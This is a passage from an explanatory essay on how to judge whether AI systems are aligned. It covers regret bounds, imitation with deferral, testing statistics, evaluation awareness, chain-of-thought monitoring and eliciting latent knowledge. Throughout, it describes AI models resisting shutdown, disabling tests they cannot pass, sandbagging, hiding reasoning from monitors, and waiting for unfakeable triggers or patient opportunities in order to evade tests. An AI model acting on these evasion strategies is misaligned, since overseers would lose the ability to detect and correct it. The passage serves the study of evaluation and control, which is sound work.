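Kosoy's proposal begins with a regret bound that evaluates the AI's choices using the user's preferences and beliefs at each moment. She thinks this is the right criterion if the AI can model those beliefs accurately. But if the user's mind is too complicated for the AI to model, the bound guarantees nothing. Kosoy worried about a middle range in which an AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not yet powerful enough to work out that it shouldn't.

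She therefore added a condition that limits what she calls "dangerousness". It compares the AI with a baseline policy, which is some fairly safe default, such as leaving the world alone and asking the user harmless questions. The comparison also needs an event S that the AI could observe, for example the arrival of a better AI. It then works as follows:

1. Calculate the user's expected utility if the AI follows the baseline policy until S happens, and after that follows whatever policy is best by the user's own lights.
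2. Calculate the user's expected utility if the AI follows its own learning algorithm until S happens, and then switches to that same best policy.
3. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 1. The difference is the AI's dangerousness with respect to S.

If the baseline gives an expected utility of 100 and the learning algorithm gives 97, the dangerousness is 3. If the learning algorithm gives 104, the dangerousness is −4, and the user gains from running the AI. An AI could leave the present untouched while permanently destroying opportunities that a better AI could have used later. The switch at S exposes this hidden damage. Both calculations continue with the best available policy after S, so the lost opportunities lower the result of step 2.

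Kosoy wants the dangerousness to be low for every such event, in any world that satisfies a few basic assumptions. These are that the baseline is fairly safe, most questions are safe to ask, and the user's beliefs don't change too fast. In effect, running the AI should not leave the user worse off than not running it.

The condition has a plausible consequence for shutdown. Suppose a user tries to turn the AI off, the user's stated beliefs support doing so, and the baseline is to comply. The AI could comply, resist without breaking anything, or do something irreversible to the user to stop the attempt. Harming the user would cause a permanent loss, so the AI would be very dangerous by this measure. Prolonged resistance would also lose value for as long as it lasted. An AI with low dangerousness could therefore resist harmlessly only for a short time, if at all, before it had to comply.

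An AI might satisfy the condition without understanding its user well. Kosoy suggested treating the user's beliefs as answers to possible questions. The AI draws questions from a fixed pool, predicts the answers and checks its predictions. Accurate predictions are evidence about the user that doesn't depend on the AI's starting assumptions. The AI then takes an action only if this evidence shows it is safe, and otherwise follows the baseline. This also addresses Kosoy's earlier example of an AI that believes it is in a simulation. If the AI's starting assumptions guarantee that waiting and asking are safe in the short term, it can't come to believe that it must act without consulting anyone.

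Kosoy acknowledged that the main open question is whether any useful AI can meet the condition. She pointed out a difficulty for a system that needs both sides of an argument to determine what the user thinks. Even if the AI becomes certain how the user would answer a question, it can't be certain that no further rebuttal would change the answer.

Shah objected that the conclusion of such a proof depends entirely on its assumptions. Kosoy replied that a proof shows whether a set of assumptions is sufficient for safety, while physics, cognitive science and experiments have to show whether the assumptions are true. As an example, Shah imagined an engineer who has never heard of resonance, the effect by which small, well-timed pushes build up into large movements. The engineer proves a bridge safe against wind and traffic, and it falls down anyway. Kosoy answered that resonance follows from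 the ordinary equations of motion, so a proof that the bridge is stable under every realistic pattern of outside forces would rule out such a collapse, even if the engineer had never thought of it.

Kosoy's answer is right about bridges because engineers know the equations of motion, but nobody has comparable equations for how a large neural network pursues a goal. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related objection about AI systems that use reinforcement learning to choose their thoughts as well as their outward actions. He argues that researchers would have to rule out the strange failures in these systems directly before they had any chance of proving a regret bound, so they couldn't use the bound to rule out those failures.

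### Cohen's cautious imitator

Cohen and his co-authors studied a narrower problem, in which an AI learns to imitate a human demonstrator and may hand any decision back to that person. The AI starts with a large collection of hypotheses, each a program that predicts what the human would do. It gives simpler programs more weight and shifts weight toward the ones that predict well. For each decision it consults the leading hypotheses, and a setting called alpha determines how many.

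Suppose an AI has two leading hypotheses about how a human would handle a payment. One gives a 90% chance that the human would approve it and a 10% chance that they would reject it. The other gives 60% and 40%. The AI takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it approves the payment with probability 60% and rejects it with probability 10%. In the remaining 30% of cases, it asks the human and learns from the answer.

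Under this rule, any single leading hypothesis can stop the AI from taking an action on its own. As long as the correct hypothesis is among the leaders, the AI is never more likely to take an action on its own than the human would be to take it. If all the other leaders predict that the human will wire the company's savings abroad, but the correct one gives that a probability of nearly zero, the AI will almost certainly ask the human.

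The guarantee is therefore relative to the risk that the human already poses. Christiano asked whether the AI's probability of catastrophe could be only slightly higher than the human's. Cohen thought so but had not proved it. His closest result had a constant factor of around 40 and depended on the starting weight of the correct hypothesis. The factor alone would turn a 0.01% risk from the human into 0.4%. Cohen was about 75% confident that this came from a weakness in the proof rather than the algorithm.

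Keeping the AI safe also takes the human's time, and Christiano pressed Cohen most on how many questions the AI would need to ask. He described a bad case, which we can illustrate with 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, only one of them correct, and 1,000 potentially catastrophic decisions. On each decision, 999 hypotheses agree and one differs. The one that differs is wrong on all but one decision, where it is the correct hypothesis and following the other 999 would cause a catastrophe. The AI can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask about all 1,000. Learning theorists usually hope the number of questions will grow with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, which would mean about 10 questions here.

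Cohen agreed with the arithmetic but thought the case was unrealistic. Most wrong hypotheses are wrong about ordinary things, so the AI would discard them in large groups early on. The remaining hypotheses can predict correctly, but some may be treacherous. A treacherous hypothesis is a program containing something like an agent with its own goals, which predicts the human accurately until a false prediction would serve those goals. In the worst case, the number of questions then grows in proportion to the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' total starting weight to the correct hypothesis's weight. Cohen didn't think that would be very bad.

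Christiano thought it could be hopeless. He imagined hypotheses a trillion bits long, and it wouldn't surprise him if the correct one took 100 more bits to describe than an effective treacherous one, a difference of one part in ten billion. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight, so the treacherous one would start with about 10³⁰ times the weight of the correct one. Cohen objected that one question is enough to expose a single treacherous hypothesis, however much weight it has. Christiano replied that if a treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, there must be around 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous programs that are still simpler than the correct one, since one could add meaningless bits to the short program.

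They also disagreed about which kind of hypothesis is simpler. Cohen expected the correct one to be simpler because it only has to work out what the human would do, while a treacherous program also has to decide when to lie about it. Christiano pointed out that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can search for a longer one and run it. A compact agent might therefore work out how to predict the human even though no direct description of the human is that compact. Christiano added that if Cohen were right, developers could just use the simplest hypothesis and would need no further protection against treachery.

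Cohen was also optimistic because treacherous hypotheses would tend to err at the same few important moments, and a single question to the human exposes every hypothesis that errs at that moment. They could make the human tire of answering questions by spreading their errors over time, but none of them would benefit from going first. Christiano answered that a competent agent would avoid a moment when the AI was almost certain to ask. He calculated that with a billion treacherous hypotheses and a budget of a billion questions, the operator should expect to lose about as much as the billionth-best opportunity for treachery is worth.

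Hubinger suggested that the treacherous hypotheses might cooperate by imitating the human perfectly until the correct hypothesis had dropped out of the leading group. Cohen replied that a low enough alpha would keep the correct hypothesis in the group. But a low alpha also means consulting more hypotheses, which again raises the question of how often the human has to answer.

I find Christiano more persuasive on how much the method would require, since nobody knows the ratio and a tiny difference in length changes it enormously. The construction is still useful for judging a system because it shows that we can limit the risk of catastrophe without identifying the treacherous hypotheses, as long as the correct one keeps its veto. But the resulting AI can do little more than imitate its demonstrator, and the rule can't be applied to today's language models because they don't keep an explicit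 list of weighted hypotheses.

### From low risk to good intent

Even a convincing bound on the risk from an AI might not be evidence of its motive. An AI that wants to escape its operator could be running on a computer with no network connection, with guards reading every output. If the guards are good enough, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years may be well under 1%. A well-meaning AI that runs a power grid and misjudges the load may easily exceed the limit.

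The word "deliberately" in the standard excludes the grid operator's mistakes, but it also means the judge must again tell a wrong motive from an honest mistake. This is easier here because the judge only has to classify catastrophes and attempts at them, rather than every wrong piece of fruit. An AI would probably have to plan and conceal such acts, which would leave more evidence of what it expected its operator to think.

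To exclude the guarded AI, the bound must also hold in other settings, including those where the guards are absent and the AI has a real chance of success. Requiring it to hold in every possible setting would be too strict, since probably no human would count as fully aligned in Carlsmith's sense, which covers every physically possible input. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith requires only safe behavior on the dangerous inputs that the AI will actually encounter. A sensible range for a judge would cover the intended use, foreseeable changes to it, and the failure of any safeguard the operator is relying on.

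The standard also needs to exclude catastrophes that the operator wants, such as a coup that an intent-aligned AI helps carry out. It then requires that the AI have a low probability of knowingly causing a catastrophe its operator would object to, across a realistic range of settings.

An intent-aligned system should meet this standard, because knowingly causing a catastrophe is incompatible with trying to do what the operator wants. Failing is therefore strong evidence of a bad motive. Passing, however, rules out only the most dangerous motives. For example, a coding assistant that cares only about getting high scores might quietly disable tests that it can't pass. It may have no interest in anything catastrophic, in which case it meets the standard while regularly working against its operator.

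### What Carlsmith counts as a solution

For some purposes, ruling those out is enough. In notes on what it would mean to solve the alignment problem, Carlsmith deliberately left out any requirement that AI systems share human values. On his account people have solved it if they meet four conditions:

- They have avoided a takeover by misaligned AI.
- They have built superintelligent AI agents of the kind that could attempt one.
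- They have gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence.
- They can get a significant portion of those benefits from the dangerous agents themselves.

People who never build such agents have avoided the problem. People who build one but keep it confined and unused have prevented a takeover but lost the benefits. People who keep an agent under control and get good work out of it have solved the problem, even if its values are quite different from theirs. Carlsmith contrasted this with a much higher bar, which he associated with Yudkowsky, that requires an AI with values so exactly right that people could give it permanent control of the future.

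His account suggests breaking the probability of a takeover into the chance that AI systems are ever in a position to attempt one, the chance that they then choose to try, and the chance that they succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 20% chance of getting into such a position, a 5% chance of then trying, and a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries. The probability of a takeover is 0.5%. It is also 0.5% for an AI that would try half the time and be sure to succeed, if strict security leaves it only a 1% chance of getting into position. An operator who sees only the overall probability can't tell these two AIs apart, even though the second is ten times as likely to attempt a takeover when it is in a position to.

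The difference matters when security stops working. Carlsmith thought it at least plausible that only another superintelligent agent could keep a superintelligent agent in check. If so, safety would depend on the motives of at least some of the AIs. Whether an AI chose to attempt a takeover would still depend partly on its circumstances, including how well it could do without one, so a change in those circumstances could invalidate an earlier verdict. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he expected that controlling motives well enough would take significant scientific progress. He hoped that AI labor would speed up that progress, so people would be relying on AI systems whose motives they did not yet know how to verify.

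### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

No calculation can set the limit on risk. People outside the company operating the AI system, such as a regulator answerable to those at risk, need a say in it, because the company collects the profits while strangers share the harm. A company loses no more from an accident that kills a million people than from a much smaller one that bankrupts it, so even a careful company may accept more risk than the public would.

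Judging by the risk of catastrophe over time also requires considering all the systems together. If twenty developers each run a system with a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%, even though each developer can truthfully report meeting a 1% limit. Releasing a new model every year raises the same problem, unless the risks from all the models count toward a single limit.

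The limit also depends on what would happen without the system. Kosoy compares running an AI with not running it. In his interview with Filan for AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure allows for the chance that alignment succeeds; if people failed completely, he expected a loss close to 100%. He added that humanity can't take many losses of 20% before its potential is gone (three in a row would leave about half).

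Someone who accepts an estimate like that could reasonably run a system with a 1% risk if it was likely to reduce the larger danger. But any developer who believes its competitors are more reckless can make the same argument, and most competitors can believe this of each other. A regulator should ask for evidence that running the system would displace a more dangerous one.

Finally, the stricter a limit is, the more confident people must be in the argument that a system meets it. Suppose a developer argues that the risk is 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, fifty times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

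## Judging by tested behaviour

The most direct way to check whether a system stays under a failure limit is to run it many times and count the failures. This is often enough for low-stakes work. A company can give a model 10,000 old customer questions, have its staff mark the answers, and get a good estimate of how often the model will answer wrongly next month. Motives are harder to test, because the worst failures are rare and a system with other aims may avoid them as long as there are signs that someone is checking.

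### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would pass all n trials less than one time in twenty.

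Three hundred clean trials therefore support a limit of 1% on the failure rate. Accepting a 1% chance of catastrophe over a billion decisions sets a limit of one in 100 billion per decision. Supporting that limit takes about 300 billion clean trials, or 300 for every decision the system will make in use. If the tester runs 10,000 copies of the model at once, the testing takes about a year when each trial is a one-second exchange of text, and about 3,400 years when each trial is an hour of work by an AI agent.

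*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post on how to stop AI systems from behaving badly after training, uses a Bayesian calculation instead. It first treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the clean trials. After n clean trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next m decisions is m/(n + m + 1). If the system makes as many decisions in use as it did in testing, that chance is about 50%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 99 trials per decision. This is lower than 300 because the calculation averages over the possible failure rates, while the rule of three uses a rate near the top of the plausible range.

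Both calculations assume that the trials resemble real use and that failures are independent. The first assumption can fail by accident, as when customers start asking about a product that didn't exist during testing. A system with other aims can also make it fail on purpose. If the system behaves well until a certain date and every trial happens before then, even 300 billion trials without a failure are no evidence about what it will do afterward. Because the same motive produced every result, the trials also aren't independent pieces of evidence about that motive.

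A misaligned system is much less likely to pass its trials and then misbehave in use if it can't tell the two apart. The post considers a system whose goal is to misbehave at least once after release, but which can't tell when it has been released. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random, at a low rate. If there are nine trials for every decision in use, the best rate gives it about a 39% chance of getting through the trials without misbehaving, and then a 10% chance of misbehaving in use, so it succeeds only about 4% of the time. Anyone relying on a clean record therefore needs to know how well the system can recognize a trial.

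### How far a pass should lower suspicion

A judge usually begins with some suspicion and wants to know how much passing a test should reduce it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is misaligned, and aligned systems always pass the test. Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 are aligned and 200 are misaligned.

If a misaligned system passes 90% of the time, 180 of the 200 pass, along with all 800 aligned ones. The chance that a system which passed is misaligned is 180/980, or about 18%. The test has barely changed the judge's opinion. If a misaligned system passes only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 20/820, or about 2.4%. Writing q for the probability that a misaligned system passes, the general formula is:

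P(misaligned, given a pass) = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8)

Researchers can't learn q from the system's own results, but they can estimate it by giving the same test to "model organisms", which are models deliberately made misaligned. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that others have used such models to study hidden objectives and deception that survives safety training. If a test catches nine out of ten of them, that is some evidence that q is about 10%. But q could be much higher for a system that acquired its motives naturally and is better at hiding them.

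Repeating a weak test makes up for its weakness only if each repetition gives a misaligned system a fresh chance of failing. The second column of the table is based on this assumption, with a 10% chance of failure each time. The third column is based on the assumption that 90% of misaligned systems recognize this kind of test and always pass it, while the other 10% always fail.

| Passes in a row | Chance of misalignment if each test is a fresh chance | Chance of misalignment if 90% recognize the test |
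|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 8% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 18% |

In the third column, repeating the same kind of test catches no misaligned systems that the first test missed. If a different kind of test caught half of those remaining, passing it would reduce the chance that the system is misaligned from 18% to about 10%. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on tests that could reveal misalignment in new ways, rather than on rewording the same scenario.

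Real aligned systems also fail sometimes, through honest mistakes. If an aligned system passes a test 95% of the time, and a misaligned one passes 99% of the time because it has more reason to take care, a pass raises a 20% chance of misalignment to about 21%. This can happen when a test mostly measures skill. A failure is strong evidence of a bad motive only if an aligned system would have been unlikely to fail in the same way.

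### Training for acceptability

If testing after training can't find rare failures, perhaps training can remove them. In 2019, Christiano proposed separating what a model must never do from what it should do well, and called the first part acceptability. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives two conditions that acceptability has to meet. First, a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average should be good enough. Second, requiring acceptable behavior on every input shouldn't make a hard task much harder.

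Honest mistakes and failing to accomplish anything both count as acceptable. A travel assistant that books the wrong hotel by mistake is behaving acceptably, but one that lies to its user about the booking is not.

Penalizing unacceptable behavior during ordinary training guarantees acceptable behavior only on average, and only for inputs like those in training. It also does nothing about a model that behaves well in training just to avoid correction. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that deal with the worst case directly.

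One of these is adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably. The developer then trains the model on what the adversary finds. A team that included Daniel Ziegler tried this on the small problem of getting a language model to continue stories without ever introducing an injury. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler said the other main part of the alignment problem is the difficulty of telling whether an AI's action was good. The story task mostly avoids that difficulty because readers can recognize an injury, so the team could concentrate on rare failures.

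The adversary may miss some failures however long it searches. Christiano imagined a model whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. An adversary would find 11 failures in an hour but only 24 in a year. A thousand adversaries would find about 34 in a year. Once the model is in use, people may put it in far more situations than any adversary has tried.

The research group FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that all machine learning systems of the time were vulnerable to adversarial attack, including superhuman game-playing systems, and warned that worst-case reliability might continue to lag behind average ability. Carlsmith makes a similar point about jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. Models can refuse these prompts, and people can tell whether they have refused, but developers still struggle to make them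 refuse reliably.

The adversary can't trigger some failures, because a deceptive model can wait for any signal that is easier to recognize than to fake. For example, a model might behave well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors had not been published when *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* appeared. The model can check a proposed answer with one multiplication, but the adversary can't produce the right answer to show it. Someone may publish the factors years later, and the model will misbehave once they appear in its input.

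Formal verification means proving mathematically that no input leads to unacceptable behavior, rather than searching for one that does. For example, engineers can prove that a small image classifier will give an image the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The proof covers every altered image within that limit, including those nobody would think to test.

Doing the same for a large language model is difficult because of its size and because a proof needs an exact statement of the property. Nobody has written one for "never deceives its user". Christiano suggested replacing the definition with a slow but trusted model of an overseer's judgment. The proof might then have to query that model an enormous number of times, which would take a lot of computation. He hoped the amount would be manageable if acceptability is easy to satisfy and takes up little of the language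 model's capacity compared with the task itself.

Christiano also suggested relaxed adversarial training, which makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing one. A description might be "an input that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description. Christiano wanted to exclude descriptions such as "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", because they already include the bad behavior they are supposed to reveal, so even a good model would fail.

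The post replaces this exclusion with a calculation. For each description, the overseer estimates the probability that a matching input will occur in use and multiplies it by the probability that the model would behave unacceptably on such an input. If there is a 10% chance that a matching input will occur and a 50% chance that the model would then misbehave, the risk is 5%. For a good model, an input that would make it murderous is extremely unlikely to occur, so a description of such an input adds almost nothing to the total risk.

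The overseer can't get the second probability by running the model, because nobody has the input. The probability has to come from some understanding of how the model works internally, so relaxed adversarial training is only partly a method of testing behaviour.

### The test that nobody can safely run

Carlsmith thinks a problem like the one in the RSA example affects every attempt to make a powerful AI safe by controlling its motives. Evaluators most want to know what the AI would do with a real opportunity to take control. To find out directly, they would have to give it that opportunity, and if the AI took it, they might be unable to correct the mistake.

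Developers have to train and test an AI on safe inputs, where it can't do irreparable harm, and hope that its good behavior carries over to dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". The range of safe inputs shrinks as the AI becomes more capable. An AI that is very good at manipulating people might be dangerous to talk to at all, and one that is good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on any available computer.

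He thinks people can be confident about behaviour they haven't directly tested. Someone can be confident that their best friend wouldn't kill them, even though the friend has never had a good opportunity to. Engineers also landed people on the Moon without first learning from a series of failed landings. But nobody in either case was trying to make the evidence misleading. An AI that wants control has a reason to behave well on safe inputs so that people will trust it with dangerous ones.

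One way around the problem is to stage a fake opportunity. Evaluators could give an AI agent an unguarded password that appears to open its own servers but opens an isolated copy. If the AI believes the scene, its choice is good evidence. Carlsmith calls these fake rogue options and doubts that they will keep working, because a more capable AI may notice that they are fake. Some would also be very hard to stage. To fake an opportunity that depends on years of technological progress, evaluators would have to invent the technology or a convincing imitation of it. Adding random noise to a model's internal numbers might reveal tendencies that it is trying to hide, though he doesn't count on that either.

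Evaluators can also offer real but weaker temptations, starting with ones where the harm would be small and easy to reverse. They might leave a little unclaimed computing time within the AI's reach, then more, and see whether its behavior changes as the amount grows. If the AI steals the time once there is enough of it, they have learned a lot about whether it is intent aligned.

Refusing is weaker evidence, because a patient AI would refuse too. Suppose it values control of its own future at 100 points and thinks it has a 50% chance of getting it later, so waiting is worth 50 points. Stealing computing time would gain it 1 point, but with a 10% chance of being discovered and losing the later opportunity. The expected loss of 5 points outweighs the gain, so the AI doesn't steal. Weaker temptations mainly expose systems that are impulsive or don't expect a better chance. Carlsmith suggests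 changing the incentives so that an AI with hidden aims does better by revealing them, which might expose some of the patient ones.

His most developed reply is to study how good behavior generalizes. In his example, an AI can press a button to get more computing power, which would help with almost any task. Developers train it not to press the button, but they never let it talk to fans of one football team, the Miami Dolphins. They want to know whether it will leave the button alone the first time it meets one. They can practice by also keeping fans of other teams out of training, then introducing them one team at a time. If the AI never presses the button with any new group, it probably won't with Dolphins fans.

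The argument works well for football because meeting Dolphins fans is much like meeting fans of any other team. A real chance at power may not resemble anything the developers can safely test. A person who has been honest about small sums for years might be corrupted by a large one, and Carlsmith worries that new power, or new kinds of reflection, could affect an AI in a similar way. The inference also depends on the AI not trying to mislead anyone about its policy. Carlsmith considers preventing that kind of deception the hardest step and is "very worried" about it.

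For the same reason, he advises developers to make a system more capable only while it is restricted to safe inputs, and to test it again before giving it dangerous options. Otherwise they change the AI and its circumstances at the same time, and its good behavior before the upgrade becomes a much poorer guide to how it will behave afterward.

Behavioural testing has one great advantage with AI, which is that an evaluator can cheaply and quickly put a model through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail each time, without the model remembering earlier attempts. A psychologist can't do this with a person. When a model misbehaves on a safe input, the evaluator can find out exactly which details matter. Carlsmith thinks evaluators may soon have tested AI systems far more thoroughly than anyone tests the people we trust with serious responsibilities.

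Developers can lose that advantage by training on their own tests. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing a test, so that a pass leaves a 2.4% chance of misalignment. If the developer trains a misaligned model until it passes, the model may learn only to pass the test. Its chance of passing then approaches 100%, and the chance of misalignment after a pass returns to 20%, the same as before the test. Using the test only to accept or reject finished models is safer, though Carlsmith warns that repeated rejection can also select for models that hide their aims, but more slowly.

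### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It affects all the methods above, because a misaligned system that recognizes tests can pass them without giving up its plans.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published a study of anti-scheming training, which is meant to stop models from secretly pursuing their own aims. They looked at covert actions, in which a model conceals what it is doing. The models often mentioned the evaluation in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When the researchers changed that reasoning to remove the awareness of being tested, misbehavior reliably increased, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation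 Awareness* also reports that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed the rate of covert actions.

Because the researchers intervened on the reasoning, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. A correlation between mentioning a test and misbehaving less might arise only because the scenarios that look most like tests are also the ones where it is easiest to behave well. The result also means that if a model acts covertly less often after anti-scheming training, it may have become less inclined to do so, or better at noticing when it is being observed. Anyone judging a real system needs to know how much of the improvement comes from each.

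In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can spot a test. They collected 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a model and asked up to five questions about it, such as whether the person making the request really needed the result. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

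Each model's performance was measured as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use (counting ties as half). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The twelve models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest. An earlier study, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), found that the ability to recognize tests also grows with model size, following a power law across several model families.

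These figures depend on how researchers collect them. Asking every model the same questions could lower the measured AUROC by as much as 0.08, because wording that works for one model may fail with another. The identity of the model in the real conversations explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. In one comparison, all six judge models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A model can therefore seem good at recognizing tests when it is partly recognizing another model's style.

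Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how well a model would notice tests without prompting, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test. A model could hide its ability by deliberately answering badly.

An AUROC also averages over all the transcripts, whereas a misaligned AI can wait for the clearest cases. Suppose an AI misbehaves only when it is confident that a situation is real, and it wrongly becomes confident in 1% of tests. A thousand varied tests would almost certainly catch it. If another AI makes that mistake in only one test in 100,000, a thousand tests have about a 1% chance of catching it. Both could have the same AUROC. The more cautious AI misses many real opportunities to misbehave, unless real use contains a sign that evaluators can't imitate,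 as in the RSA example. Evaluators therefore need to know how often an AI mistakes their most realistic tests for real use.

Many developers instead report how often a model says it is being tested. The rates vary widely. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, and Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. But in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Low rates offer limited reassurance because a model may recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal difference between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined.

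It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes what models do. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning the test had little effect on behavior. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. If so, a judge can infer little about one ability from a model's score on the other, and studies that measure only what models say can easily reach different conclusions about what models do.

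Experimenters can avoid some of this confusion by telling the model that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), all 20 models became less willing to start a war when the prompt mentioned an alignment test. A well-meaning model with no hidden goal might react this way because it takes the mention of alignment as a hint about what the user cares about. So a difference between tested and untested behaviour makes the test results an unreliable guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use, but it doesn't prove a bad motive. Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

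*Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the test with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note reduced the bias in almost all the models. It should have made no difference if they had already been behaving as if under evaluation, so the original results were probably closer to their normal behavior. An evaluator can run the same comparison on any safety test, but an unchanged result is harder to interpret. The model may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it may have recognized the test from the start. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

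## Judging by the model's reasoning and internal states

Good behavior is poor evidence of motive if the model may have recognized the test. An evaluator can learn more by examining how the model arrived at that behavior, because the developer can record every number the model computes and, for many models, the reasoning it writes down. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists interpretability results (findings about a model's internal workings) as evidence of motive, along with tests that tempt the model to misbehave and logs of misbehavior.

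### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought is the easiest evidence to read. A monitor (a person or another AI model) reads it together with the model's actions and flags any passage where the model plans to cheat or hide something. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, one agent reasoned that its peers were already taking part, which its actions alone would not have revealed.

A model that needs many steps to solve a problem has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and its written reasoning is a convenient place. An elaborate plan is therefore likely to leave traces there, though a simple one may not. The model can also leave out some of its reasons or give false ones. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile".

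Chain-of-thought monitoring has since become less reliable, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting a significant drop in monitorability "across most output token lengths", so the problem isn't confined to very short answers.

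OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The results also come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show that Astra can hide its reasoning but not that it would do so unprompted.

OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, Astra could have misbehaved less often, or the monitor could have caught a smaller share of its misbehavior. For example, if Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases, Astra could have received 40 flags by misbehaving 50 times with the same 80% detection rate, or 100 times with a 40% rate. An evaluator would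 need evidence from outside the chain of thought to tell which happened.

A written plan to deceive the operator is strong evidence of a bad motive, unless the model later rejects the plan. A chain of thought that shows no bad intent is much weaker evidence of a good motive, and it is even weaker if the developer has accidentally trained the model on its own chains of thought. OpenAI concludes that the field needs auditing techniques that go beyond reading chains of thought.

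### The diamond in the vault

An evaluator could also train the model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why this is difficult.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for the owners to follow. A neural network called the predictor works out what the vault's camera would show for each possible series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them.

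Some plans look good on camera but have bad outcomes. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, plays a film of the diamond on its pedestal, and takes the diamond. The owners would approve of this video. But the predictor could work out what the camera would show only by taking the screen into account, so its calculations contain information about the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report such information honestly. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a more capable AI might find plans that look good on all of them.

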